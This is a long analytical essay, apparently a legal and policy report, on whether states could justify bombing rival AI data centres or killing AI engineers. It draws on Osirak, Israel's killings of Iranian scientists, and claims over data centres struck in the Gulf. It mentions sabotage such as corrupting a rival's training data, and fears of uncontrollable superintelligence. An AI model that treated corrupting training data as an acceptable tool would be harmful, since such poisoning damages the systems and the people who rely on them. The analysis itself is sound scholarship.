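Delay is most valuable if one side is close to a decisive advantage. In a post that the MIRI essay quotes, Hendrycks predicts that the stage when AI systems do AI research on their own would probably last months and be visible from outside. If he is right, a five-month delay could last as long as the whole dangerous period.

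The attacker might not need to stop its rival for good, either. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. (Anyone can download an open-weight model.) If the leader lost half of its chips at the critical moment, it would lose most of such a lead, and neither country could then dominate the other.

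Those months might also give the two governments time to reach a deal. Delaney argues that a China worried enough to attack American AI projects would probably accept limits on its own AI if the United States slowed down too. Attacks that start small and grow would leave room to negotiate before a general war. If the alternative were permanent domination by a rival, or a superintelligence that nobody could control, many people would think a few months' delay justified a great deal of destruction.

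### Why the case is hard to accept

#### Nobody knows where the threshold is

Progress in AI is gradual, so a leading country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would obviously justify a war. The line Hendrycks draws at automated research is also vague, because AI already does a growing share of the work in AI companies. A model's abilities can also improve after training, as developers find better ways to use it.

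Delaney answers that a vague line can still deter. Russia, for example, is cautious even though it does not know exactly what a stray drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down. That is a fair point about threats, but a state that has already bombed its rival must persuade others that the danger was real when it struck. Delaney gives only about a 25 percent chance that threats or acts of sabotage will slow AI development by six months or more.

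#### One strike would not be enough

To keep a country at its old level by destroying half of its chips each time, the attacker would have to strike again after 5.3 months, then after another 3.7 and then after another 2.9. The intervals shorten because deliveries keep growing. Each strike would need its own legal justification. Other governments might overlook one raid, but by the third they would see the strikes as a war.

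#### The target may race harder

A government that lost its best data centers might react as Iraq did after Osirak, by working harder in secret. It could take control of the remaining chips, move its AI work underground and put the armed forces in charge. It would also have new evidence that its rival was dangerous.

War games offer a little evidence on this. The MIRI essay describes exercises its author took part in, where the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Progress slowed, but the author had not seen a game in which sabotage, or even bombing, stopped it. Real decision-makers might be more cautious than the players, who do not face real bombs.

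If delay is not enough, the attacker may feel pressure to threaten things unrelated to AI. The MIRI essay calls this a move from denial, which makes a project fail, to punishment, which makes its owner suffer. Punishment is much harder to defend as necessary and more likely to start a larger war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and that missiles landing on American soil would be a more serious provocation than such a cyberattack.

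### What would have to fail first

A state does not have to try measures that are certain to fail, but it does need a believable reason for not trying the others. Judging by the Oil Platforms case, a complaint about the particular site is the minimum. The state could also ask for talks, make its evidence public and take the dispute to the Security Council. If the target were the United States or China, a veto would prevent any binding decision, but other governments would at least see that the attacker had asked.

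#### Controls on chips

The United States has a strong alternative to bombing China's data centers, because its export controls already limit the chips China can buy. On the Council on Foreign Relations' figures, keeping three million H200 chips out of China withholds more computing power than Chinese factories could supply for at least two years. A strike that caused a shorter delay would be hard to call necessary. Washington could also tighten the controls first. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends closing gaps in them, tracking where American chips go and protecting model weights from theft. It also wants the government to prepare for international cooperation on the risks of automated AI research.

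China has some power over American supplies, but less. In October 2025 it announced broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and arms companies need, and suspended them after President Trump met Xi Jinping. China might also be able to steal a leading model instead of bombing the data center that trained it, and Wildeford and Delaney think it very probably could. Theft would do more to restore the balance than a few months' delay, and it would not require an armed attack.

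#### Agreements and resilience

The earlier limits that the MIRI essay favors could cover advanced chip production or the size of computing clusters. Governments could negotiate them years before anyone had to decide whether a model was about to become dangerous. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller also favor resilience, which a state can build without its rival's consent.

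#### Sabotage without bombs

Cyber sabotage is the most awkward alternative for anyone defending an airstrike. In their Lieber Institute article, Corn and Jensen write that corrupting China's training data might be lawful, but could be unlawful intervention if the aim were to dictate China's choices.

Obama administration officials estimated that the Stuxnet worm and related sabotage had set Iran's enrichment back by 18 months to two years, about the same delay the Pentagon claimed for the 2025 bombing. Outside experts thought the sabotage had caused a shorter delay. But if a computer worm can delay enrichment as long as a bombing campaign can, the bombing was not the last resort.

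An attacker would probably reply that it had no time for any of this. But strategists have publicly debated sabotaging rival AI projects since March 2025, and in September 2026 Stokes urged American agencies to start deciding what intelligence would justify a strike. A government that had planned for such a strike would find it hard to claim, in Webster's terms, that it had no time to deliberate.

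## From killing nuclear scientists to targeting AI engineers

A company that loses a data center normally keeps its staff, who know how to train the next model. A state that wanted a longer delay might therefore consider killing them. Israel has killed Iranian nuclear scientists for years, and the responses to those killings are the best evidence of how governments would react to the killing of AI engineers.

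### The killings in Iran

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed at least four people connected to Iran's nuclear program. Motorcyclists stuck magnetic bombs to two of the victims' cars. In November 2020, a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's nuclear weapons program before 2003 and later ran the defense ministry's research organization, SPND. Israel did not claim any of these killings at the time.

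Sources disagree on how many nuclear scientists have been killed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six deaths before June 2025. Jordan and Whitlark count ten since 2007 in *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*. Some of the deaths may have been accidents, which probably explains part of the gap.

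In June 2025 Israel killed far more scientists and said so immediately. FDD (2025) reports that nine died in the opening attacks, all veterans of the weapons program that Iran scaled down in 2003. Israel's armed forces eventually published 11 names. The Institute for Science and International Security counted 19 dead, including one scientist's wife and a prominent AI expert, who may have died only because a neighboring building exploded.

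Many of the strikes hit apartment buildings. An investigation by The Washington Post and the research group Bellingcat, summarized in The Jerusalem Post, found that the attacks on scientists killed at least 71 civilians. One strike killed ten, including a two-month-old baby.

Israel continued killing nuclear scientists in 2026. SPND's chairman, Jabal Amelian, died in the first strikes of the February war, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. An Israeli security source told CNN that the targets ranged from "the people working in laboratories" to the factories that supply them, a much larger set of targets than senior bomb designers. In March, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that Israel had "eliminated two more nuclear scientists", according to Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026).

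### What governments said

The killings before 2025 drew condemnation but no penalties. In January 2012 the United States condemned the latest car bombing and denied involvement. The European Union called Fakhrizadeh's killing a criminal act, and even the United Arab Emirates, which had just established relations with Israel, condemned it. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that a targeted killing abroad, outside an armed conflict, violates the right to life.

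In June 2025 the war drew attention away from the killings of scientists. On its first day, a senior UN official told a Security Council meeting that three leading scientists were reportedly dead. Of the Council's 15 members, only Sierra Leone mentioned them, in a sentence that also covered Iranian officials and civilians. Iran's Foreign Ministry accused Israel of grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions over its conduct of the whole campaign.

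A group of UN experts described the deaths of civilian scientists as extrajudicial killings, in a statement that mainly condemned the attack on Iran as aggression. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran said the targeted killing of scientists appeared to violate the principle of distinction, the rule that armies must not attack civilians. But the mission was badly short of staff, and its most detailed investigation of an Israeli strike, in the *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026), covered the bombing of Evin prison in Tehran, where about 80 people died.

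The reactions in 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what governments think about killing scientists. The reactions from 2010 to 2020 are better evidence, because Israel was not bombing Iran then.

### Killing in peacetime

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits states from taking life arbitrarily. The UN committee that monitors the covenant says police and other state agents may use lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect people from an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A scientist working on a weapon that does not yet exist poses no such threat, and neither does an AI researcher.

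Governments disagree about whether the covenant protects people outside their own territory. The United States has long argued that it does not, while the committee says the covenant covers anyone whose life a state's actions directly and foreseeably affect. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result under a different treaty in 2021, when it held Russia responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, in London in 2006.

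Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025) notes that the law of armed conflict applies from the first shot one state fires at another. A state that bombed an AI lab in peacetime could then argue that the strike should be judged by the rules of war, which allow more killing than human rights law does. But the UN committee holds that a state committing aggression violates the right to life of everyone it kills.

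### Direct participation in hostilities

In wartime an army may attack enemy soldiers even when they are not fighting, including scientists who belong to the armed forces. Völkerrechtsblog accepts that Fakhrizadeh may have been a member, but found no evidence that the scientists Israel killed in June 2025 were. A legal defense of the strikes published in JUSTICE (2026) says that some of them did belong to the armed forces.

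Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The best-known guide to this phrase is one that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2009, after several years of meetings with experts. It sets three conditions, all of which a civilian's act must meet:

1. The act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to harm people or objects that the law protects.
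2. The act causes this harm directly.
3. The act is designed to help one side in the conflict and hurt the other.

Weapons research usually fails the second condition. The ICRC says the act must cause the harm in one step, but a physicist's calculation leads to an explosion only after others have built the weapon, ordered its use and launched it. The experts agreed that even munitions factory workers keep their protection, so an army may bomb the factory but may not attack its workers on their way there.

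#### The case for treating some scientists as targets

A footnote in the ICRC's guide records that some experts doubted whether this protection should hold in extreme cases, such as that of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. Michael Schmitt, who attended the meetings, shared the doubt. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), he argues that a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities by doing something indispensable to the use of force. Based on the public evidence, he leaned toward thinking the June 2025 killings were lawful, but did not have enough facts to be sure.

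Hays Parks, a lawyer for the US Army, suggested in 1989 that one sign that a person is a lawful target is that the government would excuse them from military service because they are more valuable in a civilian job. The article in JUSTICE argues that the SPND scientists had exceptional expertise and were using it to prepare a nuclear attack on Israel.

Parks's argument has some force, because one physicist might affect the outcome of a war more than a thousand soldiers. But his rule covers too many people. It would include the coal miners and farm workers whom Britain kept out of the army during the Second World War because it needed coal and food, and they were clearly not combatants. Parks's own example was limited to scientists in key positions in a vital weapons program, but governments at war tend to call many programs vital.

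Timing is another difficulty. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose protection only "for such time" as they do so, and Israel killed many of the scientists at home. Schmitt compares the scientists to people who assemble roadside bombs. Several experts with military experience thought an army could attack such bomb makers even when they were away from the workshop. But those bombs would soon go off on a nearby road, whereas American intelligence agencies thought Iran was at least a year from fitting a nuclear warhead to a ballistic missile.

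According to Völkerrechtsblog, the American position is a minority view, and deliberately killing civilian scientists is a war crime. Most specialists agree that weapons research is not direct participation in hostilities. A wider rule would also expose the scientists of every nuclear power, including Israel's, to attack.

### Four people in the AI industry

In peacetime, international law would protect all of the following people from deliberate killing. Any differences between them arise only in war.

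A researcher who trains general-purpose models at a commercial lab is a civilian even on Schmitt's reading. Schmitt writes that the person must be working in order to produce or use a weapon, and that research that turns out to be useful for one is not enough. An attacking state might compare the few people able to build superintelligence to the physicists of the 1940s, but it would then have to show that they were building it to win a war already under way. That would be easier if the government had hired the lab for a crash program.

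**An engineer running a defense contract** could be a lawful target, depending on the task. Writing targeting software months in advance is design work, which the ICRC treats as part of the general war effort. Adjusting that software during an operation, or hacking the enemy's air defenses, is direct participation in hostilities under almost any interpretation. UNIDIR expects armies to need more civilian engineers near the front to keep their systems running, which would mean more engineers participating directly.

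Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) asks whether an engineer remains a target for as long as the armed forces use the software. If so, an army could kill someone who had left the company years earlier and now taught mathematics. It makes more sense to judge by what the person is doing at the time of the attack.

A data center technician who replaces failed chips and repairs cooling pumps does even less to harm the enemy directly than a munitions worker. UNIDIR asked whether work at a site with both military and civilian customers could count as direct participation in hostilities, but did not answer. Under the ICRC's interpretation, it should almost never count.

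Yet the technician may be the most likely of the four to die, because the building can be a lawful target while people are working inside. The attacker would have to count the technician as a civilian and cancel the strike if the expected civilian harm were excessive compared with the military gain.

A foreign national on a work visa has the same protection as colleagues who are citizens. Killing an Indian engineer in California would give India grounds to demand compensation, but few governments would call it an attack on India.

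The victims might also be citizens of the striking state. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, so a Chinese strike on an American lab would probably kill Chinese citizens. Beijing might therefore be more hesitant to strike, since it could hardly warn them without revealing its plan.

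### Iran's warning to technology workers

The most direct threat to technology companies' staff so far was a response to assassinations. On 31 March 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies operating in the region, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Palantir. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* reports that the Guards threatened to attack one of the companies' facilities "for every assassination in Iran", starting the next evening. The Guards told employees to leave their workplaces immediately and people living within a kilometer to evacuate.

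The Guards said American technology and AI companies were the main element in choosing and tracking the people Israel and the United States had killed. This claim had some basis. According to an article from Georgia Tech, the US military used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis during its strikes on Iran. But the Guards' list included Tesla and the bank JPMorgan and left out Anthropic and Amazon. A drone reportedly hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain the day after the threat, and Iranian media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai the day after that.

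The law of armed conflict requires attackers to warn civilians when they can, and the warning implies that the Guards regarded the staff as civilians. But a warning does not make an office a lawful target, and anyone who stays is still a civilian. The promise to destroy one building per assassination is also a threat of retaliation rather than a claim about how the enemy uses that building.

In June 2025, Israel warned Iranian scientists on social media that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Unlike the employees Iran threatened, who could go home to avoid the danger, these scientists could escape it only by changing jobs.

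Threats against AI facilities and threats against engineers could easily overlap. Dawn reports that Tehran has marked the regional headquarters and engineering offices of AI companies as valuable targets. An engineering office contains many engineers and few servers, so bombing one during working hours would mainly kill engineers.

### Whether governments would react more strongly

The victims' nationality has affected the political consequences of such attacks before. In 1962 and 1963 Israel used letter bombs and threats against West German engineers who were building rockets in Egypt. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two of its agents for threatening an engineer's daughter. The head of Mossad, Isser Harel, resigned that month after falling out with Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, who did not want to endanger relations with West Germany. Israel has faced no comparable trouble over attacks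 on Iranian scientists, whose government it already regarded as an enemy.

After a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in Salisbury in 2018, Britain organized a response in which more than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian officials. An American president whose citizens had died at an AI lab could probably get at least as much support.

AI researchers' public careers would also make people more sympathetic to them. They publish papers, give interviews and have employers who would release their names and photographs within hours. The Iranian scientists were harder to sympathize with because so much of their work was secret. In 2026 Iranian media reported that SPND's head of research, Ali Fouladvand, had died in an airstrike along with members of his family, and called him "an ordinary citizen", according to Iran International's *Research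 chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026). In PBS's *Strike on Iran*, a Washington Post journalist helping the filmmakers prepare for a trip to Iran said her team had been able to confirm only about five of the dead scientists' names.

An academic career alone did little to help the Iranian scientists. Ten of the 11 on Israel's list held university posts, and one was president of Islamic Azad University. Some had also been under sanctions for years. The UN Security Council sanctioned Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani in 2007, 18 years before Israel killed him. A commercial AI researcher would normally not be under sanctions, and AI carries less stigma than nuclear weapons.

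Large employers could press their home governments to respond, but a company that wants to keep its engineers in Abu Dhabi has reason to play down the danger. A company could also move its engineers elsewhere, which would give the attacker part of what it wanted.

The strongest reason for doubt is that Israel has faced few serious consequences for the killings, and those came from Iran. In February 2012 a magnetic bomb wounded the wife of an Israeli diplomat in New Delhi, and Israel blamed Iran. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent and to restrict inspections if sanctions stayed in place. The bill already existed, but the killing helped it pass quickly.

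A state may avoid serious retaliation even when its victim has powerful friends. In 2018, Saudi agents in Istanbul murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a Washington Post columnist who lived in the United States. American intelligence agencies concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved the operation. Washington imposed sanctions on 17 Saudis but kept its alliance with Saudi Arabia, and in July 2022 President Joe Biden met the prince in Jeddah.

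The reaction to killing AI engineers would depend heavily on who did it. If Russia or Iran killed American researchers, Western governments would probably respond at least as harshly as they did after the Salisbury poisoning. If the United States or Israel killed Chinese researchers, many of the same governments might only express concern, and China would have to decide on its own how to respond.

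## Who pays when a foreign-owned data center is destroyed

In 1981, Israel agreed to compensate the family of Damien Chaussepied, the French technician killed in its raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. It is not known to have paid Iraq for the reactor. The foreign owner of a bombed data center could seek compensation from the striking state, the host state or an insurer, but would probably struggle to get it from any of them.

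### Iraq's claim for Osirak

In Resolution 487, the UN Security Council called Iraq "entitled to appropriate redress" and noted that Israel had acknowledged responsibility. The Council did not name a sum, set a deadline or create a body to hear the claim. According to Eytan's *head of french atomic agency says iraq could not have used reactor*, France had called during the debate for Israel to pay reparations. The General Assembly demanded compensation in November 1981 and reaffirmed Iraq's entitlement five years later in *Resolution 41/12*.

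Iraq revived the claim after Saddam Hussein's fall. Globes' *Iraq to sue Israel for 1981 nuclear reactor attack* (2010) reported that the government had filed for billions of dollars at the UN. By June 2011 Iraq was seeking about $4 billion, according to Al Bawaba's *Iraq demands US$4 billion in compensation from Israel* (2011). A deputy speaker of parliament was still threatening to sue around the raid's 35th anniversary.

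Not all Iraqi leaders wanted to press the claim. President Jalal Talabani had warned that Israel would respond by demanding billions for property left behind by Jews who had fled Iraq (Peskin, 2009, *Iraq Wants Israel to Pay for Bombing Reactor 28 Years Ago*).

Paying the technician's family did not commit Israel to paying for the reactor, because a state can pay voluntarily without admitting legal fault, which is called an *ex gratia* payment. Israel had done this before, after its fighters shot down a Libyan airliner over Sinai in 1973. It offered $30,000 to each victim's family, and officials called this a "payment" instead of "compensation", according to JTA's *families of airliner disaster victims to each receive 30000 from israel*.

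### Claims against the striking state

A state that breaks international law owes full reparation for the harm it causes. The best-known statement of this rule comes from a 1928 judgment about a German-owned nitrate works that Poland had taken over at Chorzów. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that reparation must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". For a data center, that would cover the building, the chips and any lost profits the owner could prove.

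Customers would find it harder than the building's owner to recover their losses, because a claimant must show a sufficiently direct link between the unlawful act and the harm. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its invasion. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion, and it received nothing for the damage to its economy as a whole. A bank that lost a week's business when its cloud provider went down would have a stronger claim than Congo's for economy-wide damage, but a weaker one than the owner's.

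Someone must also have the power to order payment. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts it in general. A losing state can still ignore the judgment. The ICJ ruled in 1986 that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation, but Washington never paid, and a friendlier Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

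#### A claim by the home state

A company cannot sue at the International Court of Justice. Only the state whose nationality it holds can take up its claim, which lawyers call diplomatic protection. The company must normally try the striking state's courts first, but the International Law Commission's 2006 articles waive this requirement if the company had no real connection to that state. Amazon would therefore probably not need to sue in Iran's courts first if Iran destroyed one of its data centers.

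The home state may settle for less than the company lost, and it may drop the claim altogether, as Canada did with Barcelona Traction's.

Such claims sometimes lead to payment. After the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the building. Both governments wanted to repair relations, and Washington had called the bombing a mistake. A government that bombed a data center on purpose could not say that, so it would find it harder to pay without conceding that the strike was wrong.

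#### Suits in national courts

The company could try suing the striking state at home, but state immunity would usually block the suit. This rule prevents one country's courts from judging another country's sovereign acts. Most countries make an exception for commercial dealings, so a company can often sue a foreign government over an unpaid bill, but an air raid is plainly a sovereign act.

The ICJ upheld the rule in 2012, after Italian courts had allowed victims of Nazi crimes to sue Germany. It found by twelve votes to three that Italy had violated Germany's immunity, even though nobody disputed that the crimes had happened.

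An American case is even closer to a strike on a data center. In June 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft bombed the *Hercules*, a Liberian-flagged oil tanker that was in international waters and had no part in the war. The crew survived, but an unexploded bomb remained on board and the owner had to scuttle the ship. The owner sued in New York for $10 million, and Amerada Hess, which had chartered the ship, sued for $1.9 million in lost fuel. In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled that American courts could not hear the case.

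An owner would have a better chance in court if the data center stood in the United States, because American law allows some suits against foreign governments over damage done there. But the owner might win and still not be paid. After Chilean agents killed the exiled politician Orlando Letelier with a car bomb in Washington in 1976, his family won a judgment against Chile but could not collect it. Chile eventually paid under an agreement with the United States.

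#### Iraq's invasion of Kuwait

Iraq's payments through the UN Compensation Commission are the main example of an attacker compensating private owners on a large scale. In April 1991, after a coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council declared Iraq liable for direct losses to foreign governments, nationals and companies. The Council set up the commission to process claims and funded it with a share of Iraq's oil export revenue, at first up to 30 percent.

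The commission received about 2.7 million claims for a total of $352.5 billion. It awarded $52.4 billion, about 15 percent of that, and Iraq finished paying in January 2022. Individuals were generally paid before companies. The commission accepted claims for damage from either side's military operations, so owners did not need to prove which side had caused it.

Several unusual conditions made this possible. Iraq had lost the war, no permanent member of the Security Council protected it, and the Council controlled its oil sales. If China, Russia or the United States bombed a data center, that country could veto any similar arrangement.

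Ukraine's supporters are trying to arrange compensation without the UN Security Council. In 2023 they set up a register of damage caused by Russia's invasion, and in December 2025 more than 30 governments signed a convention to create a claims commission. The register is meant to cover companies too, so the foreign investors in Datagroup and Kyivstar could in principle claim for their bombed data centers. Russia rejects the process. Western governments have frozen Russian state assets but have not agreed to confiscate them to pay claims.

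#### Cables cut in a war

A striking state at war can also argue that it owes the owner nothing for lawful wartime destruction. During its 1898 war with Spain, the US Navy cut telegraph cables off Cuba owned by a British firm, the Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company. Britain took up the company's claim, and an arbitral tribunal rejected it in 1923. According to the summary *Case of the Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company, Limited* (2017), the tribunal reasoned that the company was providing Spain with a public service of military and strategic value, so the United States was entitled to cut off this means of enemy communication.

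The company got nothing. The United States had made *ex gratia* payments to some other owners but not to all of them. This unequal treatment did not help the British company in the related *Eastern Extension, Australasia and China Telegraph Company, Limited* case, which the same tribunal decided the same day.

*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) applies the Cuban case to the Amazon sites and concludes that private claims against the warring states are highly unlikely to succeed. In the Cuban case, the company's Spanish contracts required it to carry official messages, much as a cloud company may host government data.

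The prediction about money is probably right, but the precedent is weaker than it looks. In 1898 states could lawfully go to war, and the Cuban cables served enemy territory. The UN Charter has since banned aggressive war, and the commission on Kuwait made Iraq pay for the results of its unlawful invasion without asking whether each act of destruction had been lawful. Unlike Cuba, which was enemy territory, the Emirates and Bahrain said they were not parties to the 2026 war. A state that destroyed a data center in peacetime could not rely on the cable cases, because they concern the rights of states already at war.

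### Claims against the host state

It is often much easier for a foreign owner to sue the country where the building stood. In more than 2,000 investment treaties, mostly between two countries, each government makes promises to the other's investors. An investor can usually take a dispute to international arbitration without its home state's help. Tribunals commonly follow the rules of ICSID, a World Bank body for investment disputes.

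The two investment treaty promises that matter most after an attack are "full protection and security" for foreign investments and the war-loss clause, which usually has two parts. If the host state compensates anyone for war losses, it must treat foreign investors at least as well as its own citizens. If its own forces seize an investor's property, or destroy it outside combat and without military necessity, it must pay the investor.

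#### AAPL v. Sri Lanka

The leading case concerns a shrimp farm run by Serendib Seafoods, a Sri Lankan company. Asian Agricultural Products Ltd. (AAPL), a Hong Kong company, owned just under half of Serendib. According to the case summary *Asian Agricultural Products Ltd. v. The Republic of Sri Lanka*, the farm was close to a headquarters of the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state. On 28 January 1987, government forces attacked the rebels in the area. The fighting destroyed the farm, and more than twenty of its workers died.

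AAPL claimed $8 million under a treaty between Britain and Sri Lanka that also covered Hong Kong, according to UNCTAD's *AAPL v. Sri Lanka*. The tribunal decided the case in June 1990 in four steps:

1. AAPL argued that Sri Lanka had guaranteed the farm's safety and was liable whatever the cause of the damage. The tribunal disagreed. Full protection and security requires only due diligence.
2. AAPL argued that government troops had destroyed the farm without military need, so the second part of the war-loss clause applied. The tribunal found no conclusive evidence of which side had done the damage, and rejected this too.
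3. The tribunal then asked whether Sri Lanka had taken reasonable care. The farm's managers had been cooperating with the authorities, who could have asked them to remove suspected rebels from the staff before sending in troops. Because the government had not tried this, it was liable.
4. The tribunal valued AAPL's share of the farm's physical assets, after subtracting debts, at $460,000. It awarded nothing for future profits because the farm had only just begun exporting.

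AAPL got about 6 percent of what it had asked for. Sri Lanka also had to pay a third of the company's legal costs, or $54,972.40, according to italaw's *Asian Agricultural Products Ltd. (AAPL) v. Republic of Sri Lanka*.

One arbitrator, Asante, agreed with the other two in rejecting AAPL's main arguments, but said in *Dissenting Opinion of Samuel K.B. Asante* that Sri Lanka should therefore not have been liable at all. Most later tribunals have nevertheless accepted the due diligence standard. More than 50 decisions had cited the case by 2010, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *20 years of investment treaty jurisprudence* (2010).

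#### What the award would mean for a data center

AAPL won compensation although the farm belonged to a Sri Lankan company in which it held a minority stake. The *Barcelona Traction* rule on company nationality would have been a serious obstacle at the ICJ. An American company that owned an Emirati subsidiary could avoid the rule in the same way if a suitable treaty existed.

The tribunal's method would leave owners who had borrowed heavily with smaller claims. Suppose a data center was worth $10 billion, banks had lent $7 billion of that, and a foreign company owned 60 percent of the shares. The company's claim would be 60 percent of the remaining $3 billion, or $1.8 billion. The banks would have to bring their own claims, which many treaties allow because they count loans as investments. The owner of a data center with years of accounts could also claim lost profits, which the owner of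 a newly opened one might not get.

Proving that the host had been careless would be harder. Few governments can stop every drone, and due diligence does not require them to. A host's duty may grow after the first attack, because the host then knows the danger. In 2017 a tribunal held Egypt liable for failing to protect a gas pipeline in Sinai that saboteurs had attacked repeatedly.

Hickey and colleagues describe other wartime disputes between owners and host governments, such as when a government stops paying its cloud bills, takes over a data center for emergency use or keeps staff out. An owner would have a stronger case in these disputes because the host itself would have caused the loss. But many treaties let governments take measures to protect their essential security, and a host at war would invoke that exception.

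#### Why investment treaties rarely reach the attacker

Under an investment treaty, each country protects the other's investors on its own territory. If Iran bombs an American building in the Emirates, the investment is not in Iran, so even a treaty between Iran and the United States would normally not cover it.

An attacking state can take on investment-treaty duties to foreign owners if it takes control of the territory where their property stands. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukrainian companies that lost property there brought claims under Russia's investment treaty with Ukraine, and tribunals accepted that Russia's duties extended to land it controlled. In 2023, one tribunal ordered Russia to pay Naftogaz, Ukraine's state energy company, $5 billion. A state that bombs a data center without taking control of the territory does not acquire these duties.

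The owner can therefore bring a claim against the host country before a tribunal, but it usually has no tribunal for a claim against the attacking country.

### Insurers and customers

Ordinary insurance for property damage and lost business often excludes war. Owners can buy separate cover for war or political violence, but Abuwasel describes it as complex and says insurers often contest claims. If an insurer pays, it normally takes over the owner's claim against whoever caused the damage and then faces the same immunity problem.

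The war exclusion would probably apply to a preventive strike even in peacetime. The drug company Merck lost about $1.4 billion to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that several governments blamed on Russia's military. Its insurance policies excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war", but a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that this did not cover the cyberattack, because the words implied military action. A missile strike is military action even if no war has begun. An owner might therefore have been insured against sabotage by hackers but not against bombs, although many insurers have since rewritten their policies to exclude cyberattacks by states too.

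Customers seeking compensation would turn to their contracts. Many include a *force majeure* clause, which excuses a party that cannot perform because of an extraordinary event outside its control. Hickey and colleagues note that whether the provider is excused depends on whether the clause names war or refers only generally to unforeseeable events, and on whether the provider had made contingency plans.

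In 2017 three levels of Dubai's courts ruled against an aviation company that had canceled a charter flight when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. According to Abuwasel, the judges held that the company had promised to provide the flight, not just to try, and that a business signing contracts during a regional war should expect disruption. By this reasoning, a cloud provider would have to refund its customers and bear its own costs.

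Cloud contracts usually make customers responsible for their own backups and limit what a provider owes, often to about a year's fees. That is small compensation for a company that has lost its only copy of its records. Providers signing contracts in the Gulf since the March attacks may find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen an attack.

### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

Iran's responsibility would be easy to prove. The Revolutionary Guards said they carried out the March attacks, and in July they said they had hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). In September AWS said it could not restart several damaged sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AWS has committed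 to replacing the damaged equipment.

| Route | Amazon's position |
|---|---|
| American claim against Iran at the ICJ | No obvious basis, since the United States gave notice in 2018 that it was ending the 1955 friendship treaty that Iran had used in *Oil Platforms* |
| Claim by the Emirates or Bahrain against Iran | Good in law, and could include damage to foreign-owned buildings, but no court has jurisdiction |
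| Suit against Iran in the United States | An exception to immunity covers state sponsors of terrorism, but property claims must accompany a claim for death or injury in the same attack |
| Treaty claim against Bahrain | Possible under a US treaty in force since 2001, if Bahrain failed to take reasonable care |
| Treaty claim against the Emirates | No investment treaty with the United States, though a subsidiary in another country might have one |
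| Insurance | Ordinary policies usually exclude war, and any special cover is not public |

Amazon does not appear to have made a public claim against anyone. Suing Bahrain or the Emirates would mean accusing one of its government customers of carelessness while under attack.

Gulf governments have made the demands for reparation so far. The UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution by consensus calling for full reparation for all victims of Iran's strikes, according to The New Arab's *UN rights council demands 'reparation' for Iran strikes on Gulf*. In May, Bahrain told the Security Council that Iran owed it full reparation for an attack on a petrochemical plant. In October, the foreign ministers of the six Gulf Cooperation Council states asked the Security Council to make Iran pay, the Russian news site Vesti reported.

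On 5 November Bahrain, speaking for the whole group, repeated the demand in the General Assembly's legal committee. *Gulf states call on Iran to make reparations for attacks* (News Made Clear, 2026), an article written with AI, reports that the UN's account of the speech mentions no particular attack or sum. On 13 November the GCC's secretary general took the demand to the Security Council (Massoud, 2026, *GCC demands Iran pay full compensation for attacks on Gulf states*). The Council's March resolution had not ordered Iran to pay, and no compensation fund exists.

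Iran responded by renewing its April demand that the Gulf states pay reparations, the kind of counterclaim Talabani had feared from Israel. According to Press TV's *Persian Gulf Arab states must pay reparations for role in war* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry warned the Gulf states not to "reopen the old wounds" of the 1980s, when they had supported Iraq against Iran. Iran could make a stronger claim against the United States, since many international lawyers think the American attack was unlawful.

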